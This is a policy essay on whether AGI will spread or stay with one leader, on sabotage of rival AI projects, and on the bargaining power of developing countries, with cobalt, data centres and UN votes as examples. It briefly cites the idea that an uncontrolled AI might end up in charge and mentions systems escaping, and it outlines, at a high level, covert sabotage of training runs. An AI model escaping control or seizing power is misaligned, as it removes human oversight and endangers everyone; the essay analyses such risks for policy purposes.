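Both governments had praised the spread of their AI, but moved to restrict it once models became good enough at hacking to frighten them. On the day Washington lifted its controls, the director of the CIA compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons, according to Sobhan. An AGI would be better at hacking, and at many other things, than anything either government has restricted so far, so a developing country should expect both to restrict it more tightly. Anthropic had paying customers in America who wanted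 Fable 5 back, which may have helped end the cut-off after 18 days. But if a government kept an AGI for its own use, nobody in that country would be losing money while foreigners waited for access.

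## Will AGI stay with one leader or spread?

Suppose an American company builds AGI in the spring of 2030, and a Chinese company releases an open model of the same ability that autumn. Ghana could then get AGI much as it gets AI today, by finding a supplier and machines to run it on. It would also need better defences, because criminals could download the same model. If instead the American system improved so fast that nobody ever caught up, Ghana's access would depend on the US government, whose restraint would matter more than anything Ghana could buy.

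A ministry that expects AGI to spread should spend its money on engineers, electricity and security, while one that expects a single leader should put more effort into treaties that take effect before anyone takes a large lead. Most countries will have to divide limited resources between the two.

### How a lead of months could become permanent

The argument for a lasting lead starts with AI that does AI research. At present a rival can catch up by hiring researchers, reading papers and studying other companies' products. If AI did most of the research, the developer with the best system would also have the best researchers, and would use them to build an even better one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* calls this view the dominance doctrine. Its supporters expect the gap to widen faster and faster, so that even a small lead becomes impossible to close. They think shortages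 of chips or power might only slow the process, because AI could also design better chips and speed up their production.

Chips strengthen the argument because automated researchers run on them. A country with seven times as many chips could run about seven times as many automated researchers and test more of their ideas. Segal warns that if training stays hugely expensive and AI can rapidly improve itself, even the middle powers will never catch up.

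A lead would also last longer if the leader kept its best system secret. Followers now learn a lot from published research and from the answers of models they can rent. A company that used an AGI only internally would deny them both sources. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to encourage this kind of secrecy, although spies might breach it.

They also describe how such a lead could end the independence of other states. A superintelligence might find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. The rival's nuclear weapons would then no longer protect it, and the leader could give orders to everyone. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the United States to race for this position and then offer China a deal on safety. Rendall and colleagues object that his plan assumes China would do nothing while it lost the race.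 They add that an American monopoly could help a dictator take over at home, and that an AI nobody controlled might end up in charge instead of any state.

At most one side can win such a race, and it won't necessarily be the United States. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence yet. They also point out that the US government has allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, which would be odd if it were in an all-out race.

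James Fearon, the political scientist who wrote about the commitment problem, doubts that AGI would overturn nuclear deterrence. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that nobody could test a disarming first strike before relying on it, and that the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random or keep its controls off any network. If he is right, even a state far ahead in AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

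This argument is persuasive about China, but it doesn't apply to countries without nuclear weapons, such as Ghana. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes a "strategic monopoly", which would cancel other states' nuclear deterrents, from "subnuclear dominance", which would not. Subnuclear dominance might come from a cyberweapon that could wreck a country's power grid and banks at once. India and Pakistan would still have their nuclear deterrents, but the leader could coerce almost every other developing country. These countries could therefore lose their independence while the two superpowers were still deterring each other.

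### How far behind the followers are

So far, followers have kept up fairly well. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index of general ability, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index. It has also found that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by four to fourteen months, with an average of seven.

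The size of the lag depends partly on how one measures it. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, explains that one can compare a follower with the leading model just above it or the one just below it, or draw a smooth trend through all of them. Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model from April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. The lag is five months if one compares it with Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5, and more than eight months if one compares it with GPT-5, which scored 150.0.

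Hacking skill matters more than general ability to a country worried about its security. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and on attacks against simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model released in June 2026, did about as well as the best American models from four months before. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag of open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. AISI warns against applying the result to other skills or assuming that open models will quickly match the big jump in hacking ability that two American models made in April.

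That second warning was sensible. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, the best open model on its cyber index, six to seven months behind on hacking. In September, open models had also trailed by about seven months on an unusual visual reasoning test, in which AI has to work out how to assemble IKEA furniture.

Other estimates disagree about whether China is catching up. Stanford's annual AI Index described the gap between American and Chinese models as "effectively closed", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026). Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI, the American government's testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI thinks the gap is widening, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*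 notes that independent measurements show it roughly constant and that CAISI probably has a political agenda.

Kimi K3 can be used to argue either that AGI will spread or that it will stay with one leader. When Moonshot launched the model in July, it beat the best American models in one comparison of web-page coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it performed well below the most recent leading models at hacking. A company can catch up on the skills that customers see and popular rankings measure before it catches up on others.

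Popular tests may also understate how far followers in general trail the leader. The blog post *How far behind are open models* compares results on public tests with results on private ones, which developers cannot prepare for. It finds that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large on the private tests, although some of the difference may arise because testers ran the open models on outside companies' servers that handled them badly. A four-month gap on public tests could therefore mean seven or eight months in practice. None of these figures includes models that companies have built but not released, so the true lead is probably somewhat longer.

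Even an eight-month lag is short by the standards of most technology. In a 2023 pitch to investors, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up afterwards. That has not happened yet, but it still could, since some of those models are only months old.

### What a lag of four months means

How much a lag matters depends on how fast the leader is moving. Suppose the longest task that AI can complete, measured by how long a person would need for it, doubles every four months. If the leader's AI can do a 32-hour task, a follower four months behind can do a 16-hour one. But if AI starts to speed up its own development and the doubling time falls to one month, the same lag is four doublings, and the follower can do only a 2-hour task.

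In general, the leader's tasks are longer by a factor of 2 raised to the power of the lag divided by the doubling time.

| Follower's lag | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.5 times | 2 times | 16 times |
| 7 months | 2 times | 3.4 times | 128 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 8 times | 4,096 times |

The last column assumes that the follower speeds up too and stays the same number of months behind. If the follower still relied on human researchers, it would fall further behind each month. The column also assumes that nothing slows the leader, though shortages of chips, electricity or good experiments might do so quite soon.

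A hospital in Kumasi might not mind being four months behind. It wants a system good enough to plan its drug orders, and it would get one four months late at either speed. A bank in Accra has more reason to worry, because its attackers may have the leader's model, and the table shows how large its disadvantage would then be. Countries can therefore tolerate a lag in schools and clinics much better than in cyber defence, warfare or industries that compete for foreign customers.

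Nobody has yet seen the sudden acceleration in the last column. In September 2026, Cunningham and others found that the feedback from AI into AI research was not yet self-sustaining. Epoch's index is consistent with this. Its frontier has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, and the line should bend upwards if AI were already greatly speeding up its own improvement. The steady rise is less impressive because companies have spent far more on chips each year. But the line could still bend later, and it would probably look much the same until shortly before AI took over most of the research.

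### The same model on fewer chips

A country that downloads a leading model can't have it taken away, but it does not become as powerful as the country that built it. Hendrycks and colleagues write that power will depend on how capable AI systems are and how many chips a country has to run them. If one copy of an AGI might do the work of a good engineer, a million copies could do the work of an entire industry, but each copy needs computing power and electricity.

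Suppose, for illustration, that one chip can run enough copies of an AGI model to do the work of ten office employees. A superpower with five million chips would have the equivalent of 50 million extra employees, while a country running the same model on 500 chips would have the equivalent of 5,000.

The table compares Epoch's estimate of who received the AI computing capacity added between 2022 and June 2026 with population.

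| | Share of new AI computing capacity | Share of world population | Capacity per person, compared with all other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 4% | 75 times |
| China | 10% | 17% | 2.5 times |
| All other countries | 18% | 79% | 1 |

Segal uses an older estimate, in which the United States had about 75 per cent of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters in May 2025 and China had 15 per cent. The two estimates measure different things, so they do not show that China's share has fallen. In both, other countries have only a small share, and most of it belongs to rich countries.

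Limited electricity would hold back many countries even if somebody gave them the chips. At the power use per chip in Leicht's plan for a joint frontier model, 30,000 chips would need 50 to 60 megawatts, roughly a tenth of what all of Malawi's power stations can produce.

Followers can get more out of the chips they have, though. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh as much computation to train as GPT-5 and came within 2 points of it less than six months later, although the computation figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Some open models are also far cheaper to run. AISI calculated that, on hacking tasks both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task at advertised prices and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the frontier within a year. A district hospital could use such a model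 without waiting for a national data centre.

This evidence makes it more likely than not that the first AGI's abilities would spread within a year or so, unless a government stopped companies from releasing such models or AI research suddenly accelerated. The capacity to run AGI at scale would spread much more slowly. A developing country should therefore prepare to have access to a very good model but only a tiny fraction of the superpowers' AI workforce. It should also expect criminals to have good models. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. Public offices that install updates months late are easy targets for such attacks.

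### Would rivals sabotage the leader?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the superpowers would not let each other pull away. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang now leads AI at Meta. They argue that an American superintelligence would leave China at America's mercy if the Americans controlled it, and in danger along with everyone else if they lost control. China would therefore do better to disable the project first, and Washington would reason the same way about a Chinese project. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and think it already describes relations between the two countries.

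The sabotage could begin covertly, with spies finding out what the rival was training. Blackmailed employees might then tamper with the data, or hackers might spoil the training run in ways that looked like ordinary faults. If that failed, a state could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or a nearby power station, and then use missiles. The last step would be threats against targets unrelated to AI. Burying a data centre would offer poor protection, because it would still be open to hackers and disloyal staff. It could also take three to five times as long to build and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

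To keep this standoff from turning into war, Hendrycks and colleagues want both sides to make clear in advance how they would respond to each kind of provocation. They also recommend building large data centres far from cities and allowing inspections to distinguish dangerous training runs from ordinary services. If the threat worked, developing countries would gain, since neither superpower could dominate them and both would have a reason to accept inspectors.

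Critics doubt that it would work. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a government risking war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless, and consider it unclear whether cyberattacks alone would be enough. Leaders might dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it was too late to stop, or they might strike too early. Nobody has defined the moment when a training run becomes a bid for dominance, whereas everyone can recognise a nuclear explosion. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, which may be wrong. He also notes that a victim may not know who carried out a covert attack, which makes such attacks harder to deter by threatening retaliation.

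Sabotage also gets less effective as AI spreads. Destroying a data centre achieves little if copies of the model exist elsewhere, or if better algorithms let researchers carry on with fewer chips. The threat of sabotage might delay an open attempt at dominance, but a small country can't rely on it for protection.

It might harm poor countries even in peacetime. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track advanced chips as they track enriched uranium, and to keep the most dangerous models away from terrorists and "rogue actors". That is reasonable for a model that could help design a biological weapon. But a supplier that is unsure about a buyer may refuse to sell, and a university in Chad would find it harder to prove its good intentions than one in Denmark.

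### What sabotage would do to everyone else

Computer weapons can spread beyond their targets. Hendrycks and colleagues compare their idea with Stuxnet, the malware that damaged machines at an Iranian uranium plant. When the security company Symantec counted infected computers in 2010, about 18 per cent were in Indonesia and 8 per cent in India. Stuxnet did little harm there because its makers designed it to attack only particular industrial equipment. A program written to wreck data centre cooling systems could do much more damage, since data centres around the world use similar equipment.

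Outages would harm other countries even if no program escaped. Companies may train new models and serve customers from the same buildings, so an attack on a training run could also cut off foreign customers. Attacking the power station instead would also cut electricity to nearby homes and hospitals.

Governments that want to put large data centres in remote places may find a desert in a poorer country attractive. The host would become a target itself, but it could reduce the risk by accepting only machines that run existing models for customers rather than train frontier models, and by letting outside inspectors confirm this. The investor might pay less for such a site.

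The worst case is a war over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. Fighting could stop all exports of new chips, and poor countries would be the last to get any that remained. Their existing servers would keep running until parts wore out, so a hospital network that relies on its own machines should buy spares before a war starts. Spares would not help much if the war became nuclear, because smoke from burning cities could ruin harvests even in countries not involved.

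## How much bargaining power developing countries have

Whether AGI spreads or stays with one leader, countries without their own will have to ask others for help, such as chips, access to AGI, or a warning when a system escapes. What they get depends largely on what they can withhold. Withholding something is powerful if it hurts the other side a lot, nobody else can soon supply it, and the country withholding it can bear its own losses in the meantime.

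Most writing on AI risk treats developing countries as bystanders. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, disagree, especially about India, Singapore and some coalitions. They argue that companies might train dangerous AI on machines in these countries, depend on workers there to correct it, and release open models that local developers could make more dangerous. These three claims are partly about the power to cause or prevent harm, which a country can have even if it has little to sell. The paper also argues that developing countries have shaped international rules before and could do so again.

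### Cobalt and two export bans

The paper leaves out minerals, where a few poor countries have the most bargaining power. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mined about 73 per cent of the world's cobalt in 2025, according to Ewing's *Cobalt* (2026), a US Geological Survey summary. In February 2025, with prices at a nine-year low, Congo banned cobalt exports. In October it replaced the ban with a quota of 96,600 tonnes a year for 2026 and 2027, which S&P Global puts at 48.2 per cent of the country's 2024 production. By December the price had risen from about $22,000 a tonne to $57,000, according to Semafor's *DR Congo’s cobalt quotas force miners to stockpile, pivot, or pause* (2026).

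Other suppliers then filled much of the gap. Analysts at Benchmark Mineral Intelligence say in Investing News Network's *Cobalt Market Forecast* (2026) that Chinese refiners used Indonesian material, recycled batteries and stocks larger than many traders had thought. Indonesia raised its output by a quarter in 2025, and according to the Cobalt Institute it supplied more that year than Congo exported. By 23 November 2026 the price was back to about $33,000. Congo announced a second ban that day, and the price rose by a third within the week, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *Cobalt jumps 33% ahead of Congo export ban* (2026).

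A country that sells 48 per cent as much needs a price about 2.1 times as high to earn the same. At $57,000, the cobalt price was 2.6 times its low, so Congo was earning more than if it had sold everything at that low. At $33,000, the price was only 1.5 times the low, and Congo was earning roughly 28 per cent less. This comparison slightly understates the benefit of the quotas, because the price might have fallen further without them and Congo can sell the remaining cobalt later. Even so, Congo had three-quarters of the world's supply and held an easy advantage for only about a year.

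Cobalt is also poorly suited to bargaining over AI, because it goes mostly into batteries and, in the United States, into alloys for jet engines. China refines roughly three-quarters of it, and Chinese companies are the largest exporters from Congo, according to Investing News Network's *DRC Reinstates Export Ban to Boost Cobalt Prices* (2026). An export ban therefore hurts Chinese refiners first. Americans used only $320 million worth of cobalt in 2025 and could pay twice as much without much difficulty. A complete cut-off would be more serious, because a factory that lacks even one cheap part has to stop.

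More advanced AI would probably make minerals worth more at first, as companies built data centres and robots. Later it might help chemists find substitutes. Cobalt-free batteries, for example, already have a large share of the Chinese market. But opening a mine takes years even with brilliant engineers, so minerals should hold their value longer than any desk work.

### Electricity, land and customers

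The United States has 4,438 data centres, India 296, Brazil 214 and the whole of Africa about 260, according to *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai. The difference in capacity is much larger, because a small data centre in Kigali counts the same as an enormous one in Texas.

Before construction of a data center starts, the company can switch host countries in months. Malaysia, the Gulf states and Brazil all want the investment, and building in Nigeria can cost as much as $15 million per megawatt. Once the data center is built, the company cannot move it, and the government can demand better terms. Political scientists call this the obsolescing bargain. It worked for many countries with oil wells and copper mines, but it should work less well here, because the owner has to replace the chips every few years and can stop sending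 them. Investors also anticipate such demands and offer less at the start to a government they don't trust to keep the original terms.

Electricity will probably become more valuable as AI grows, at least until suppliers catch up with demand. A country with spare hydropower should therefore negotiate while companies are short of electricity.

The first 2023 claim, about training in developing countries, has held up only in part. Abungu and colleagues relied on an estimate that a 10-megawatt data centre could host the training of the most capable models, but Leicht's plan for a frontier project needs 5 to 6 gigawatts. They also thought that countries like India were unlikely to lose access to the best chips. Washington's November list of countries whose chip imports need a licence includes Singapore, their other main example, but not India. India could still host a serious training run. They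 advised host governments to make operators report large training runs and admit inspectors, and that advice is still sensible and cheap to follow.

Customers are harder to replace than land. Over 900 million Indians, about 65 per cent of the population, use the internet, and no other market open to American AI companies is as large. But if 100 million of them paid $5 a month, the companies would receive $6 billion a year, about 2 per cent of the $285.9 billion that private investors put into American AI in 2025. Losing India would inconvenience the American companies and help their Chinese competitors, but the American companies would survive. In low-income countries, only about 27 per cent of people were online in 2024, so their markets give them far less bargaining power.

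Users are worth most while companies are still competing for them. If AGI later produced goods mainly for rich people and other AI-run businesses, poor customers would matter less, as Lechuga López and Lara fear.

### Work that AI is learning to do

The second claim is about reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers and mark the better ones, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. OpenAI hired a contractor, Sama, whose workers in Kenya labelled data for about $13 to $16 a day. Abungu and colleagues suggest that governments raise wages or taxes in this industry, both to protect workers and to make dangerous AI more expensive to build.

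This claim is much weaker now than when the paper was published. The paper warned that AI feedback might replace people, and developers now rely heavily on automatic training. DeepSeek's R1, for example, learned much of its reasoning from mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. If Kenya taxed the remaining work, contractors could probably move it to another country within weeks. Better pay is a good aim, but it gives Kenya almost no influence over AGI.

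Local data is a somewhat stronger asset. Leading systems still misunderstand most spoken Yoruba, and only Yoruba speakers can supply natural recordings. But once a company has a recording, it can keep copying it, so Nigeria can effectively sell it only once. Future models may also need fewer examples to learn a language. A country with useful data should ask for payment or a working product when it delivers the data.

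The third claim, that developers in these countries could modify open models in dangerous ways, has held up best. In 2023 the paper had to rely largely on Meta's openness, but several Chinese companies now release models that trail the frontier by months. India and Singapore have people who can modify them, but so does Denmark, so this ability is not particular to developing countries. A government gains some influence if it can police such work. Abungu and colleagues want developers who modify the strongest models to assess the risks and report them, but admit that many governments lack competent agencies to enforce this.

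Skilled people are a poor bargaining tool because a state can't easily withhold them. Most of the AI researchers trained in India have left, and American companies recruit them individually without asking the Indian government. As AI takes over more programming and research, those companies will have less need for foreign engineers, but the engineers' own governments may need them more, to check what a supplier has installed. Ghana wants 10,000 senior AI researchers by 2035. If AGI arrives before then, they might find fewer jobs abroad than they hoped but still be very useful to Ghana's government.

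### Votes

The roughly 130 countries of the Global South hold about two-thirds of the seats in the UN General Assembly, and each controls its own vote. But a superpower can move negotiations to another forum, as the United States and China did when they set up their private channel for AI incidents.

Cai and Guan point out that developing countries have the most influence in the bodies least able to bind anyone. UN General Assembly resolutions are recommendations. Engineers write many of the technical standards in specialised bodies where poor countries are barely present, and the American government decides who may buy American chips. Developing countries' votes would matter more if an inspection treaty needed nearly every country to join, but they would count for almost nothing if a dominant state no longer cared what others thought.

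The fourth of the 2023 claims is therefore half right. Abungu and colleagues show that poor countries have changed important agreements, including the climate treaties, which ask more of rich countries than of poor ones. In their best example, a World Trade Organization agreement of the 1990s required at least 20 years of patent protection, which made new HIV drugs too expensive for most Africans who needed them. In June 2001 African governments and about 16 others demanded a special discussion. That November the organisation's members declared that governments could decide when to license cheap copies, and in 2003 they let countries without drug factories import them.

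The campaign for generic drugs had one narrow demand and an obvious emergency. Its supporters could also block the new round of trade talks that rich countries wanted, and Indian factories could make the drugs. Even so, the rule for importing them was so cumbersome that for years only Rwanda used it. Developing countries could make a similarly narrow demand about AI, but Indian factories can't copy an AGI the way they could copy the drugs.

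### Four kinds of country

A coalition needs members who want the same thing. Cai and Guan divide the countries of the Global South into four types by what they can do and what their governments want. The table shows some of their examples, with rankings from an index of 195 economies.

| Type | Examples | Rank for government AI readiness | Data centres in each | Main interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
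| Development-first | Nigeria, Kenya, Rwanda, Ghana, Senegal | 68–96 | 3–28 | AI for farms, clinics and schools, and money for the basics |
| Rule-balancing | Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Vietnam, Philippines | 34–46 | 42–198 | Flexible regional rules that avoid choosing a side |
| Sovereignty-shaping | India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates | 15–27 | 57–296 | Their own computing power and a hand in writing the rules |
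| External-embedding | Costa Rica, Uruguay, Cambodia | 55–118 | 10–12 | Cheap help and ready-made rules |

If these governments tried to agree on a demand about chips, they would want different things. India would want more chips for its own companies, and Malaysia would want to keep renting computing power to foreigners. Rwanda, with three data centres, would care more about cheap access to someone else's computing power. A Pacific island might mainly want cyclone warnings and a contract it could leave.

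Developing countries also depend on different suppliers, some on American cloud services and others on Chinese equipment. Cai and Guan conclude that the Global South is unlikely to become a "third pole" soon, and expect looser co-operation on affordable computing, open models, local-language data and AI for public services.

The paper comes from a Chinese university and describes China's initiatives warmly, but its conclusion does not suit Beijing, which likes to speak for a united South. The classification is rougher than it looks, because it relies partly on judgement, covers about 22 countries and regions, and includes some rich states. A better classification would probably lead to the same conclusion, since India and Fiji would still want different things. The conclusion's weakness is that the four proposed subjects for co-operation are easy to agree on, such as better data in Swahili,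 and none would give anyone a say over an AGI.

### Bargaining together and selling separately

Even countries that agree on a demand can undercut one another. Suppose a superpower needs six of ten governments to sign a treaty. If all ten hold out, it will pay each of them $100 million a year, or $1 billion in total. Instead, it offers $20 million a year to the first six that sign and nothing to the rest. A government that expects six others to sign will get nothing by refusing, so it hurries to sign first. The superpower ends up paying $120 million a year, although all ten governments would have been better off if they had all held out.

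In December 2025 Congo signed a separate partnership that gives American investors the first chance to bid for designated mineral projects, according to Associated Press' *World's biggest producer Congo suspends export of cobalt critical for rechargeable batteries* (2026). Congo and Indonesia together mine about 87 per cent of the world's cobalt. If they limited sales jointly, buyers would have far fewer alternative suppliers, but when Congo limits sales alone, Indonesia gains customers. Indonesia has little reason to limit its own sales unless Congo offers it something in return.

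Oil exporters gained bargaining power in the 1970s by acting together. In October 1973 Arab producers cut output and stopped selling to the United States because it supported Israel, while OPEC, the exporters' organisation, raised prices from about $3 a barrel to nearly $12 by January 1974. Importers had no quick substitute. But high prices paid for new wells in Alaska and the North Sea, people bought smaller cars, and some OPEC members sold more than they had agreed. The price collapsed in 1986. The rest of the world had taken about ten years to find alternatives to OPEC's oil, compared with roughly one for Congo's cobalt.

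Other developing countries hoped to share in that success. In May 1974 the General Assembly called for a New International Economic Order, with fairer prices for raw materials, transfers of technology and more control over foreign companies. The oil exporters did not cut off supplies to win these changes, and many poor countries were struggling to pay for oil. In February 1975 the European Community offered 46 African, Caribbean and Pacific states aid and easier access to its market. This was a good deal for those states and gave them less reason to fight for a new order. When a debt crisis began in 1982, many governments had to seek help from the same countries they had wanted to pressure, and the programme faded.

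A coalition on AI would need to make separate deals less tempting. Members could publish every offer they received and insist that better terms for one apply to all. They could also sign only once enough of them were ready, as the middle-power plan does with its 20 per cent trigger. These measures take lawyers and diplomats, and Cai and Guan note that the countries that most need collective action have the fewest resources for it. It would be more realistic to start with five or six governments making a single demand than with 130 governments issuing a manifesto.

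### What 128 speeches bought

Developing countries have at least got AI widely discussed at the UN. Khalilur Rahman, the Bangladeshi foreign minister who chaired the UN's annual debate in September 2026, said that 128 delegations had raised AI, up from five in 2022. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026) reports that Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council that developing countries must not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic attended the same session, but President Trump has called the risks of AI a hoax.

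So far the attention seems to have won developing countries a place on the agenda and little else. The UN Panel and the Global Dialogue already existed, and the Global Fund on AI was still a proposal. At the BRICS summit that month, leaders called for wider access to AI, and South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, proposed an international mechanism for independent scientific evaluation, according to an opinion piece on ITWeb. BRICS could set up such a mechanism without American permission, although people would reasonably ask how independently it would judge Chinese models.

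Abungu and colleagues worried in 2023 that developing countries might see highly capable AI as essential to growth and so support weak safety rules. This has partly happened. The World Bank suggests that AI could bring a century of development in a decade, and many African governments resist rules that focus on frontier risks. But hopes for growth have not ended concern about safety, since much of the September debate was about controlling AI.

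Ten weeks after Wagner's speech, Congo stopped its cobalt exports. The regulator cited low prices and full warehouses, and asked for nothing connected with AI. The government could have offered Washington a reliable supply of cobalt in exchange for exempting one inspected public data centre from the American near-ban on selling Congo advanced chips. Washington might have refused, but the request would have tied Congo's complaint to something Americans want.

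### Using leverage before it shrinks

If Powell is right about promises, the superpowers will probably concede less as they come to need other countries less. Advanced AI would speed this up by replacing foreign workers and finding substitutes for foreign materials. Lock-in would weaken a country's threat to leave, and a superpower that had won the race would no longer have to compete with its rival for other countries' support.

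If a country could win concessions worth 100 today and its leverage fell by a fifth each year, it could win about 51 after three years and about 33 after five. Nobody knows the real rate, and leverage may rise before it falls. Electricity and minerals could become more valuable during the construction boom, and another serious accident might make the United States and China more eager for a treaty that needs many signatures. Waiting also gives a government time to learn which systems it needs, which it may not yet know.

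The right time to bargain depends on the asset. Data work is already losing value, and the bargaining value of skilled people will probably fall next, so a country should not build its plans around either. A country with copper or hydropower can wait a little and sell in stages. Votes are most useful while a new body's founders are still writing its rules, because members with a veto rarely give it up afterwards.

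Developing countries should first demand things that a superpower can grant at little expense now, might refuse later and could not easily take back, such as installed computers, trained engineers and copies of good models. Next, they should seek a vote or a share in any founding treaty, while their signatures still have value. Lower prices and better products in local languages can wait, because companies that want customers may provide them anyway.
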